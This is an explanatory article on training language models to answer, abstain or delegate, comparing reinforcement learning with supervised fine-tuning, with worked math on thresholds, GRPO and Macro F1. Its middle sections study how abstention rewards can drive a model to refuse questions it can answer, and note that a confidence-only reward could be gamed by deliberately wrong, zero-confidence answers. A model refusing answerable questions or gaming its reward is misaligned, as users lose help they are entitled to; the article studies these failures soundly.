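# Training language models to abstain or delegate: reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

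## Answering, abstaining and handing off: terms and measures

A language model can answer a question, decline to answer it (*abstain*), or pass it to something more capable, whether a larger model, a tool, or a person (*delegate*). Choosing well depends on *self-assessment*, the model's judgement of whether it can answer that question correctly. Developers have two main methods for training this judgement, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

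A small model running on a phone, with a much larger one available over the network, might be asked for the last two digits of 7 to the power of 2026. The answer is 49, since the last two digits of successive powers of 7 cycle through 07, 49, 43 and 01. The small model may identify the cycle, or it may make a mistake in the multiplication.

If the phone's local model answers and gets the sum wrong, the user receives a false number with no warning that it may be wrong. If it abstains when it would have been right, the user goes without an answer that was available. A needless hand-off probably still produces the right answer, but someone pays for the larger model, the user waits, and the question leaves the phone. The larger model can also fail, and then the user has paid for a wrong answer. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) studied such an arrangement in *Capability Self-Assessment in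 Large Language Models*, with Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) as the local model and the far larger Qwen3-235B-A22B in the cloud.

### What a mistake costs, and the reject option

The best choice between answering, abstaining and delegating is the one with the lowest average penalty. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer, 3 for an abstention and 1 for a call to the larger model, which gets a tenth of such questions wrong. Delegating then has an average penalty of 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. The average penalty for answering is 10 times the small model's chance of error, so the small model should answer when that chance is below 20% and delegate when it is higher. If the phone is offline, the model can't delegate, so it should answer when its chance of error is below 30% and abstain when it is higher.

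Pattern recognition researchers call declining to answer the *reject option*, which goes back to machines that read print. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) looked for the system with the lowest expected loss when errors and rejections each carry a weight. The classical statement of the rule for when to reject comes from his 1970 paper. As Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) restate it in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the system takes the best available answer, calculates its expected loss given the input, and abstains if that loss exceeds the loss from rejecting.

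The effects of errors and referrals are often hard to measure on one scale, for instance when an error harms a patient and a referral takes an hour of a doctor's time. Franc and colleagues analyse two formulations that avoid this problem. One sets a maximum error rate and answers as many questions as possible. The other sets a minimum share of questions to answer and makes the error rate as low as possible. They prove that Chow's strategy solves both. It accepts cases whose expected loss is below a threshold and rejects those above it, though cases exactly at the threshold sometimes require a random choice.

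El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, formally defined coverage and risk. *Coverage* is the share of questions that the system answers. *Risk* is the average loss on those answers, which is the share that are wrong when answers are simply right or wrong. Reducing risk tends to reduce coverage, and a system can always reach zero risk by answering nothing. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that, for linear classifiers, there is a distribution of data on which any learner that guarantees zero risk must reject every input. Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, later extended the approach to deep networks, with a risk level that the user sets in advance. Work on language models usually uses the term *selective prediction* instead of selective classification.

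These rules are easy to apply when the chance of error is known. For a language model, that chance must be estimated, and a poor estimate leads to wrong choices even if the costs were set carefully.

### Three grounds for not answering

A model can refuse to answer for reasons unrelated to its ability. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, distinguishes three grounds for abstaining.

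Some questions cannot be answered from the information the asker supplied. No model or person can answer "Anna bought pens at two euros each; what did she pay?" because the number of pens is missing. Wen and colleagues also include in this category ambiguous questions and questions about things nobody could know.

Other questions have an answer, but the model is likely to get it wrong. Which questions these are depends on the model. For example, only some models are likely to get the last digits of 7 to the power of 2026 wrong.

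A system may also decline for policy reasons, either because an answer would compromise safety, privacy or fairness, or because the user has asked for its personal opinions.

Training in self-assessment is mainly about the limits of the particular model. Delegating to a stronger model makes most sense when those limits are the reason for not answering. If a question leaves out how many pens Anna bought, the stronger model can't know either, and a forbidden request is still forbidden after a hand-off. A model may use the same words, such as "I can't help with that", in all three cases, so a count of refusals alone is poor evidence of self-assessment.

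### When the judgement happens, and where

A model can estimate its chance of answering correctly before it produces an answer, or it can judge an answer that already exists. Yang and colleagues compare one score of each kind. P(Yes) is the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether it could answer a question correctly, before attempting it. For P(True), the model first writes a solution, then sees it together with the question and gives a probability that the solution is correct.

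Judging beforehand takes less computation. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a full solution could take up to 4,096 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and a model that delegates at once generates none of them. Judging afterwards provides more evidence. The solution may contain a visibly doubtful step, or a developer can sample several solutions and check whether they agree. If four out of five end in 49, that is some reason to trust the answer.

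Methods also differ in where the decision to abstain is made. In *abstention training*, the model itself learns to write "I don't know" in place of an answer. In *selective answering*, the model always writes an answer, and a separate confidence score decides whether the user sees it. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operator can raise or lower an external threshold, whereas a model that has learned to abstain keeps the answer rate its training produced. With an adjustable threshold, one model can serve both a cautious medical application and a casual quiz.

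Two decisions can be made equally early but differ in whether they are made inside or outside the model's output. Thresholding P(Yes) applies an external cut-off to an early judgement, whereas the model that Yang and colleagues train outputs the decision to solve or delegate itself, just as early.

### Two ways to train the judgement

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is further training on examples that pair an input with a target output. It adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of the target more probable. If the small model cannot solve the powers-of-7 question, the training example pairs that question with the decision "delegate", either alone or after a short written reason. Yang and colleagues tried targets with no reason, with a reason the model itself had written before training, and with a reason written by a stronger model.

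In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model learns from its own outputs rather than from target text. A program scores the outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For each question, Yang and colleagues sampled sixteen outputs, each with reasoning and a decision, and the score depended only on whether the decision was right. Researchers call such training *on-policy* because the model learns from text it currently produces. Other RL schemes let the model attempt the question or abstain, and reward abstaining less than a correct answer but more than a wrong one.

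To train a model to decide whether to solve a question or delegate it, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, the developer has to know which questions the model can solve. An ordinary dataset contains the right answers but not this information, so researchers let the model attempt each question several times, check the results, and give the question a *capability label* that marks it as solvable or not.

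Yang and colleagues used five attempts per question and applied one of two rules, depending on the subject. For mathematics with open-ended answers, at least one attempt had to be correct (*any-correct*). For multiple-choice science, at least three had to be correct (*majority-correct*), and the options were shuffled each time. The stricter rule guards against guessing. The science questions have about ten options, so a model that picked at random would pass the any-correct test on 41% of them and the majority-correct test on fewer than 1%.

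The any-correct rule is generous even without guessing. If a model solves a question with probability *p* on a single attempt, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. With *p* at 0.2, the question is labelled "solvable" about two times in three, although a user who gets a single answer will usually see a wrong one. More attempts would raise that chance, so the meaning of "solvable" depends on the number of attempts.

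Labels also vary by chance. If a question with *p* = 0.2 is labelled twice, the two labels disagree 44% of the time. Most questions are more clear-cut. For two small models on mathematics and programming problems, Yang and colleagues estimate that two rounds of labelling with no training in between would disagree 5.4% of the time on average.

A label reflects what the model could do when it made the attempts, and training may change that. Yang and colleagues trained on labels from the original model. They then repeated the five attempts with each trained model and tested it against these *re-probed labels*. Zhang and colleagues note that RL schemes can skip the labelling step if they score attempted answers directly.

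### Scoring the decisions

The simplest score is the share of correct decisions, but it is misleading when one kind of question dominates. A model that can solve 90 out of 100 questions scores 90% by never delegating. Yang and colleagues mainly use *Macro F1*. In their worked example, the model can solve 60 out of 100 questions and marks 70 as "solve", 50 of them correctly.

| | Marked "solve" | Marked "delegate" | Total |
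|---|---|---|---|
| Model can solve | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Model cannot solve | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions given a mark that should have it) and recall (the share of questions that should have the mark that receive it), so it is low if either is low. For "solve", precision is 50/70, or 0.71, and recall is 50/60, or 0.83, so F1 is 0.77. For "delegate", precision is 20/30, or 0.67, and recall is 20/40, or 0.50, so F1 is 0.57. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, about 0.67.

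For comparison, a model that marked all 100 of these questions "solve" would have a Macro F1 of 0.375, although 60% of its decisions would be correct. A model that assigned the same 70 "solve" marks at random would score about 0.49. Both values depend on the mix of questions, so Macro F1 scores from different test sets are not directly comparable.

From the same table, coverage is 70%. If the labels exactly matched the results of a single attempt, risk would be 20/70, or 29%, compared with 40% for a model that answered everything. Macro F1 doesn't account for how much each kind of error matters in practice, so we can't use it to determine whether ten needless calls to the larger model are better or worse than twenty wrong answers.

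Macro F1 against re-probed labels can also miss damage to the model. If training destroys half of a model's skill at mathematics, and the model then delegates exactly the questions it can no longer solve, its Macro F1 is still perfect. Yang and colleagues therefore also report the *Capability Ratio*, which is the model's accuracy at solving the problems after training as a percentage of its accuracy before. A model that solved 60% of the test questions before training and solves 57% afterwards has a Capability Ratio of 0.57/0.60, or 95%. Because the ratio compares average accuracy, a model that can no longer solve ten questions but has learned to solve ten others would still score 100%.

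Studies of abstention often report a single number, and Zhang and colleagues show how this misleads. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model does better on the share of all questions answered wrongly (0.05% against 8%) but worse on the share answered correctly (4.95% against 72%).

Each of these scores implicitly assigns a value to abstaining. Overall accuracy counts an abstention as an error, whereas the rate of wrong answers counts it as a success, so a model could lower that rate by withholding answers at random. Subtracting the rate of wrong answers from overall accuracy places an abstention halfway between a correct answer and a wrong one, which is also a judgment about how bad abstaining is. Accuracy on answered questions alone avoids that judgment but leaves out how many questions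 went unanswered.

These numbers are not enough to determine which model is better at distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones. The second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. Zhang and colleagues hold coverage fixed by adjusting the threshold of a selective-answering system until it answers the same share of questions as the abstention-trained model, and then compare the two risks.

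## Theory: what each training objective teaches

### Two objectives that contain the same decision

If *x* is the instruction together with a question and *o* is the target output, the supervised loss that Yang and colleagues minimise is the sum over all training examples of

−log P(*o* | *x*).

The simplest targets are the bare labels "solve" and "delegate". Take a set of questions that the model cannot tell apart, such as multiplications of similar length, and let *s* be the share of them with the label "solve". If the model gives "solve" the probability *q* on each, its average loss is

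−*s* log *q* − (1 − *s*) log(1 − *q*).

The slope of this expression is −*s*/*q* + (1 − *s*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* = *s*. The ideal supervised model therefore gives each label its true probability. If 80% of these questions have the label "solve", the model outputs "solve" with probability 0.8.

In reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues give a reward of +1 when the decision matches the label and −1 when it doesn't. The average reward on the same questions is (2*q* − 1)(2*s* − 1). With *s* at 0.8, this equals 0.6 × (2*q* − 1), which increases linearly with *q* and is highest at *q* = 1, so the ideal RL model always chooses the likelier label.

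In theory, both models give the same decision. Rounding the supervised model's 0.8 up to 1 gives "solve", which the RL model outputs directly. The supervised model also holds more information, because it distinguishes a probability of 0.8 from one of 0.55. If RL produces better decisions in practice, the cause must be something other than the ideal solutions.

One such cause is how the decision is read off the model. Language models usually generate text by sampling, so a supervised model that gives "solve" a probability of 0.8 says "solve" 80% of the time and "delegate" 20% of the time. If that probability is accurate, the model is right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases, whereas always choosing the likelier label is right in 80%. When the likelier label has probability *s*, the gap is (1 − *s*)(2*s* − 1), which is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when *s* is 0.75.

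Yang and colleagues drew one decision per question at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so their supervised models were subject to this loss. When a model outputs only a label, the developer can easily avoid the loss by taking the more probable word. Avoiding it is harder when the model writes a reason first, because the reason usually determines the decision. The developer would then have to sample several reasons and take a majority vote of the resulting decisions.

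Sampling can't explain why a model gets worse at solving the problems themselves. One proposed explanation is that off-policy training makes a model forget more than on-policy training does.

### The success rate that a label implies

Both objectives also inherit whatever the labelling rule counts as solvable. Under the any-correct rule with five attempts, a question with single-attempt success rate *p* is more likely than not to get the label "solve" when

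1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ > 1/2, or *p* > 1 − 0.5^(1/5) ≈ 0.13.

A model trained perfectly on any-correct labels would therefore choose to solve questions that it gets right only 13% of the time. With the penalties in the phone example, the small model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%. Better training on the same labels would not close that gap.

A developer can move the cut-off by changing the rule. The cut-off is 50% if three of five attempts must be correct, and 87% if all five must be. Under the any-correct rule, making more attempts lowers the cut-off, to about 7% with ten.

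### Rewards for abstaining

Rewards for abstaining set the cut-off directly, without capability labels. A *ternary reward* gives +1 for a correct answer, *r* for an abstention and −*L* for a wrong answer. If the chance of being correct is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* = (1 + *L*)*p* − *L*.

Answering is better than abstaining when this exceeds *r*, which means when

*p* > (*L* + *r*)/(1 + *L*).

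| Wrong answer | Abstention | Answer when the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| −1 | 0 | 50% |
| −10 | 0 | 91% |
| −1 | −0.5 | 25% |
| −1 | +0.5 | 75% |

The first row is ordinary RL for accuracy, which penalizes a wrong answer no more than an abstention, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher average reward than "I don't know". In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) keep *r* at 0 and vary *L* according to how harmful errors are. The second row shows the rewards for TruthRL, an abstention-training method that Zhang and colleagues use as a comparison.

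The threshold is the difference between the rewards for abstaining and for a wrong answer, divided by the difference between the rewards for a correct answer and a wrong one. Doubling every reward or adding the same constant to each therefore leaves the threshold unchanged. The same calculation gives the phone's 80% rule for delegating, with rewards of 0 for a correct answer, −2 for delegating and −10 for a wrong answer.

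### How GRPO turns scores into updates

These thresholds describe the best possible policy. Whether training reaches it depends on how the algorithm uses the scores.

GRPO samples a group of outputs for each question and scores each one relative to the group. The relative score, or *advantage*, is

*A* = (reward − group mean)/group standard deviation.

The algorithm then adjusts the model to increase the average of

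min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*) − β·KL.

Here *ρ* is the probability of an output under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Clipping *ρ* removes the incentive to change an output's probability by more than a set proportion in one round. The last term penalizes KL divergence from a reference model, normally the model before training. Yang and colleagues used groups of 16, ε = 0.2 and β = 0.01.

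Suppose 15 of the 16 decisions on a question are right and one is wrong, with rewards of +1 and −1. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each right decision has an advantage of 0.125/0.484, or about +0.26, and the wrong one has an advantage of −1.875/0.484, or about −3.87. The wrong decision's advantage is as large in magnitude as those of the 15 right decisions combined, so rare errors still have a strong effect on training.

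If all 16 decisions are alike, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. This is harmless if the decisions are right, but if they are wrong, the question does nothing to correct the error. A model that chooses "solve" with probability 0.99 produces 16 identical decisions 85% of the time, and one that chooses it with probability 0.999 does so 98% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that models often choose "solve" on nearly every question before training, so they started some models with a warm-up on questions that drew both decisions.

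The difficulty extends beyond GRPO. Let *v* be the log-odds of saying "solve", so that the probability of saying it is *q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)). A small change in *v* changes *q* by *q*(1 − *q*) times as much, and this factor is close to zero when *q* is near 0 or 1. Consider a question that the model should delegate but marks "solve" with probability 0.99. The average ±1 reward has a slope of about 0.02 with respect to *v*, whereas the supervised loss has a slope of 0.99, about fifty times larger. Supervised training provides "delegate" as a target even if the model rarely chooses it, whereas RL depends on the model sampling that decision.

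### The argument that abstention rewards lead to collapse

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, fails to protect against a drift to one extreme just when that protection is needed.

They analyse the ternary reward with *r* = 0. Let *q* now be the probability of answering, *v* its log-odds, and *v*₀ the log-odds before training. The average gain from answering a question instead of abstaining is *m* = (1 + *L*)*p* − *L*. The combined push on *v* from the reward and the KL penalty is

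*q*(1 − *q*) × [*m* − β(*v* − *v*₀)].

Both terms are multiplied by *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. As the model approaches total abstention, the reward signal and the pull back towards the original model therefore both shrink towards zero.

If each question had its own adjustable *v*, this would merely slow training. The bracket would keep its sign, and *v* would settle at *v*₀ + *m*/β, which is on the correct side of the threshold for all but borderline questions. But a language model uses the same parameters for all questions.

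Suppose the model gets half of the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. If *L* is 4.5, the threshold is 82%, so the model should answer only the first half. Answering an easy question gains 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. Training therefore lowers any parameter that shifts the log-odds of answering on every question at once, which makes the model abstain on easy questions as well as hard ones. If *L* is 1, the average gain is 0.8 and the average loss is 0.6, so training raises the shared parameter and the model doesn't collapse into abstaining.

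Che and colleagues' result depends on three conditions. Answering everything must lose reward on average, and the model must sometimes abstain during training. Questions must share a *bounded readout*, meaning that the model's internal confidence signal can shift the log-odds of answering only within limits. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse in the class of models they analyse.

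The KL penalty is also weak because, for a model that starts by answering 88% of questions, abstaining on all of them gives a KL divergence of only ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With β at 0.01, that reduces the reward by 0.02. The KL divergence in the opposite direction would grow without limit as the answer rate approached zero, but standard RL training does not use it.

A developer could easily miss the problem because the training curve looks like steady improvement. The average reward is negative while the model answers everything, and it rises towards zero as the model stops answering.

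GRPO's division by the standard deviation introduces another error. Once answers are rare, a group of 16 typically contains at most one. A single answer among 15 abstentions, which score 0, has an advantage of +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty *L*, so the threshold for answering moves to 50%. With *L* at 4.5, training would encourage answers to questions with a success rate between 50% and 82%, even though abstaining on them has a higher expected reward.

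### Testing the collapse argument

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. They mixed a group of questions it answered well with a group it answered badly, so that answering everything would lose reward. The first token of each output had to be one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so they could read the exact probability of answering. Their RL algorithm did not divide by the standard deviation, so it could not introduce the error that this division causes in GRPO.

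On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer these questions, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. When the training was repeated without the reward signal from questions it answered badly, the median stayed at 1.000. This links the abstention on easy questions to the losses on hard ones, as predicted. At the end of the collapsed runs, the gradients from the reward and from the KL penalty on the decision to answer were both practically zero.

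In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, the probability also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps and then recovered, ending with a median of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. The theory allows for such a recovery but predicts that it can come very late.

The experiments are good evidence that the mechanism can operate in a real language model, but weaker evidence about how often it does, because the researchers built the training mixture to meet their own condition, tested one model family, and fixed where the model refuses. Their proof does not cover an ordinary transformer that uses the same parameters to refuse and to write answers. The condition may be common. On a 2025 knowledge benchmark that Che and colleagues cite, at least 33 of the more than 36 public models tested scored below zero with *L* at 1.

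Mohamadi and colleagues provide a partly independent check. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles, allowing it to answer "I don't know" after reasoning freely. Even the model trained with no penalty got about 15% of puzzles wrong, so answering everything loses reward when *L* is 10 or 20, since those penalties set thresholds of 91% and 95%.

With *L* at 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything, which earns 0. This was far from the best available policy, since the model trained with *L* at 10 earned an average of 0.559 when Mohamadi and colleagues scored it with a penalty of 20. During training with *L* at 10, abstention on the easier puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and then fell to 10% by step 300, while abstention on the harder ones stayed above 95%.

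The first result fits the collapse argument well. The second fits only partly, because recovery took a few hundred steps, while the 7-billion-parameter model in the other study needed thousands. Recovery may have been faster here because the model never completely stopped answering the easier puzzles, so some of its outputs still earned a reward that could guide training.

Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided runaway refusal because it sets *L* at 1, where GRPO's distortion has no effect, and because its training data may not have made answering every question a losing policy. But Zhang and colleagues report that models trained to abstain tend to settle into a narrow, conservative range of answer rates.

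### Rewards that score stated confidence

Another approach leaves abstention to a threshold applied after training, as in selective answering. During training the model answers every question and states how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model in this way with a reward that combines correctness with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated confidence *c* and the outcome:

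reward = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81.

To see which confidence is best, suppose that the answer is correct with probability *p*. The average Brier penalty is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term does not depend on *c*, and the first is zero only when *c* = *p*, so only reporting the true probability maximizes the average reward. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. The log loss in supervised fine-tuning is proper too, which is why its ideal solution was also the true probability.

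Without the correctness term, a model could get a perfect Brier score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. With both terms, a model whose stated confidence equals its probability *p* of being correct earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. This reward increases with *p*, so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right.

Replacing the Brier score with the log score breaks this guarantee. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, reported with 30% confidence, would earn about 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, less than the 0 earned by a certainly wrong answer reported with zero confidence. Even with more weight on correctness, the average reward would still be negative for some small values of *p*, the chance of being right, because the log score is unbounded.

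Che and colleagues point out a weakness in weighting correctness and confidence equally. The average reward, *p*², is flat at zero, so a model that is certain to be wrong, and says so, gains almost nothing from a slight improvement. They recommend giving correctness a weight above 1. With a weight of 2, the average reward becomes *p* + *p*², which has a positive slope at zero.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten confidence bands. On HotpotQA, a dataset of multi-step factual questions, the model trained with RL for correctness alone had a calibration error of 0.37, and the model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.03. Their accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On mathematics, the calibration errors were 0.26 and 0.10. Prompting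 the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its HotpotQA error only to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

Calibration alone is not enough for good decisions about individual questions. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to withhold. A better measure is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On mathematics, the model trained with the combined reward scored 0.67. A separate classifier, which Damani and colleagues trained by supervised learning on the outputs of the correctness-only model, scored 0.78 with the same calibration error. The classifier requires a second large model, but its result counts against any general claim that RL is better than supervised learning for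 training self-assessment.

Che and colleagues propose confidence scoring as the remedy for collapse. The slope of the average Brier reward with respect to *c* is 2(*p* − *c*), which has no factor that vanishes when the model stops answering. In their trials, a small linear layer on top of the model produced the confidence value. When the model instead writes its confidence as text, as in the work of Damani and colleagues, sampling that text brings back a factor like *q*(1 − *q*). Che and colleagues expect this to do little harm in practice because language models usually begin training overconfident rather than near zero confidence.

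*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* describes a model that learns to state its probability of being correct and to abstain when that probability falls below a threshold set by the user. On competition mathematics, Mohamadi and colleagues compared models trained with ternary rewards to a model trained to state its confidence, with a threshold applied afterwards. The stated-confidence model did as well as the ternary-reward models when errors were not penalized, but the ternary-reward models scored higher when they were, especially at high penalties.

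## How supervised fine-tuning erodes the ability being assessed

A model uses the same weights to solve problems and to judge whether it can solve them, so training its judgement can also change which problems it can solve. The model can then learn its original capability labels perfectly and still make poor decisions, because the labels no longer match its abilities.

Suppose a model can solve 70 of 100 questions and is trained to mark exactly those 70 "solve". If the training also leaves it able to solve only 15 of them, 55 of its "solve" decisions are now wrong. Its Macro F1 is still 1 against the original labels, but 0.44 against labels made by probing the model again after training.

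### Fitting labels that have gone out of date

Yang and colleagues observed this in Qwen3-4B, which they trained on science questions for three epochs (passes through the training data). With bare labels as targets, the model's agreement with the original labels kept rising, but its agreement with re-probed labels fell. Its accuracy on the questions dropped sharply after the first epoch. In their main comparison, this model ended with 20.7% of its original accuracy and a Macro F1 of 0.31, down from 0.42 before training. Under RL, agreement with both sets of labels rose and accuracy stayed at its original level.

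A developer who checked only the original labels would see steady progress in both runs and miss the damage.

### How much ability each method preserved

The comparison covered six models from two families, Qwen3 and OLMo2, trained separately for mathematics and science. The table shows their Capability Ratios in per cent, with mathematics before science.

| Model | SFT, label only | SFT, own reason | SFT, teacher's reason | RL |
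|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.5 / 37.3 | 91.9 / 89.5 | 73.1 / 81.1 | 98.8 / 102.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 / 20.7 | 95.0 / 86.9 | 96.4 / 87.6 | 100.7 / 101.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.2 / 49.1 | 98.8 / 91.5 | 102.3 / 94.0 | 101.4 / 101.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.3 / 6.7 | 98.2 / 92.5 | 106.2 / 95.1 | 100.9 / 100.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2.1 / 0.6 | 96.6 / 88.5 | 92.8 / 76.8 | 101.9 / 106.7 |
| OLMo2-13B | 3.0 / 5.0 | 49.7 / 76.4 | 72.2 / 61.2 | 100.8 / 99.6 |

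On average, label-only SFT preserved 33.7% of the original accuracy in mathematics and 19.9% in science. The two versions with written reasons averaged between 82.6% and 90.5%, depending on the version and the subject. RL averaged 100.8% in mathematics and 102.0% in science.

The label-only average for mathematics combines widely varying results, from 2.1% for OLMo2-7B to 89.2% for Qwen3-8B. Larger models aren't reliably protected from losing accuracy, since Qwen3-14B kept 84.3% of its accuracy in mathematics but 6.7% in science. More training may have contributed to the larger loss in science. Yang and colleagues trained for one epoch in mathematics and three in science, where the dataset was also larger, so each model saw about 4.3 times as many science examples. But the two smallest Qwen3 models lost more in mathematics, which the difference in training doesn't explain.

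The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was also ten times higher for SFT than for RL (10⁻⁵ against 10⁻⁶), so some of the difference in the table may come from larger updates rather than the training objective.

Label-only SFT produced good decisions where it left the solver mostly intact. In mathematics, its Macro F1 was 0.76 for Qwen3-8B and 0.73 for Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.77 and 0.75 for RL. Qwen3-4B's poor decisions in science after label-only SFT are therefore weak evidence that SFT can't teach self-assessment, because the same training had badly damaged the model's ability to solve the questions it was making decisions about.

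### Lost knowledge or a new habit

Label-only training trains a model on thousands of questions with only a label as the target for each. The model may lose its ability to solve such questions. It may also learn to reply with just a label, which doesn't answer the question, even when the instruction asks for a solution. In both cases, its measured accuracy collapses.

The science scores suggest that habit plays a part. With about ten options per question, a model that guessed every answer would get about 10% right. OLMo2-7B had a Capability Ratio of 0.6%, so its final accuracy was at most 0.6%, however good it was before training. By the same reasoning, OLMo2-13B got at most 5.0% right and Qwen3-14B at most 6.7%. Ignorance alone doesn't explain scores that far below guessing. These models probably often failed to choose an option, or gave one in a form that the checking program couldn't read,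 though they may have lost knowledge as well.

The easiest test would be to read the outputs and count the replies that consist of a label. For a stronger test, a researcher could supply the first line of a worked solution and let the model continue. For multiple-choice questions, a researcher could also compare the probabilities that the model gives to the option letters. If accuracy returned, that would show the knowledge had survived. Che and colleagues used a similar check when they forced their collapsed model to answer and found its knowledge intact.

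Another test is to retrain the damaged model briefly on a few solved problems from an unrelated subject, such as history, and then measure its performance in mathematics. A quick recovery would suggest that the model had acquired a habit rather than lost its mathematical ability, because history examples can't teach it mathematics.

Yang and colleagues report no such test on their label-only models, but other research on forgetting makes the habit explanation plausible. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that restored apparently lost abilities with a little retraining, and one that did so with a carefully chosen prompt. Those studies did not involve self-assessment, so how much of the decline under label-only SFT comes from habit and how much from lost knowledge remains unmeasured.

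### Repairs to supervised training

In a separate experiment on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, with three runs per method, Yang and colleagues tried to preserve the models' ability to solve problems. They based every modification of SFT on the version with teacher-written reasons. Each cell below gives Macro F1, then the Capability Ratio in per cent.

| Method | 1.7B, math | 4B, math | 1.7B, science | 4B, science |
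|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0.64 / 72.4 | 0.67 / 97.3 | 0.58 / 84.5 | 0.60 / 88.6 |
| LoRA | 0.73 / 99.0 | 0.62 / 100.1 | 0.51 / 100.0 | 0.54 / 99.5 |
| KL penalty | 0.63 / 90.6 | 0.66 / 97.5 | 0.60 / 92.0 | 0.59 / 90.4 |
| Solved problems mixed in | 0.63 / 94.6 | 0.75 / 100.2 | 0.55 / 82.0 | 0.61 / 96.4 |
| Same warm-up as RL | 0.69 / 72.2 | 0.71 / 97.4 | 0.59 / 82.1 | 0.65 / 89.0 |
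| Probe on frozen weights | 0.70 / 100 | 0.71 / 100 | 0.55 / 100 | 0.56 / 100 |
| RL | 0.84 / 100.3 | 0.85 / 102.8 | 0.66 / 101.3 | 0.67 / 101.5 |

For the *lower learning rate*, they tried 10⁻⁶ alongside the original 10⁻⁵ and kept the better setting. Qwen3-1.7B still lost more than a quarter of its accuracy in mathematics, almost the same loss as in the main comparison. Because the original rate was one of the candidates, this row may understate how well a lower rate protects the solver. On other tasks, Chen and colleagues found that a rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the model then learned the new task less well, even with more epochs.

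*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices whose product it adds to them. For a weight matrix *W* with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, the adapted model uses *W* + *sBA*, where *s* is a fixed scale, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows. Training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 4.2 million. With LoRA, the models kept 99.0–100.1% of their accuracy, so SFT doesn't have to damage the solver. But their Macro F1 was only 0.51 to 0.73, compared with 0.66 to 0.85 for RL.

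Yang and colleagues suggest that the matrices LoRA adds have too little capacity for the task. Their probe results make this doubtful, because a classifier that changed none of the solver's weights had a higher Macro F1 than LoRA in three of the four settings. Too little training may also be a cause. Each LoRA run made only 31 updates in mathematics and 47 in science, and the two learning rates tested differed by a factor of 100. The results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.07 for Qwen3-1.7B in mathematics.

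The *KL penalty* is 0.05 times the KL divergence between the original and trained models' outputs, added to the loss. It preserved more ability than the lower learning rate in all four settings, but the models still lost between 2.5% and 9.6% of their accuracy, and their decisions improved little or not at all.

To *mix in solved problems*, the researchers paired each self-assessment example with a training question and the shortest correct solution the original model had produced. With this method, Qwen3-4B kept all its accuracy in mathematics and reached the highest Macro F1 of any supervised method there. But Qwen3-1.7B kept only 82.0% of its accuracy in science, slightly less than with the lower learning rate alone. Choosing the shortest solutions may have led the model to skip reasoning it needed.

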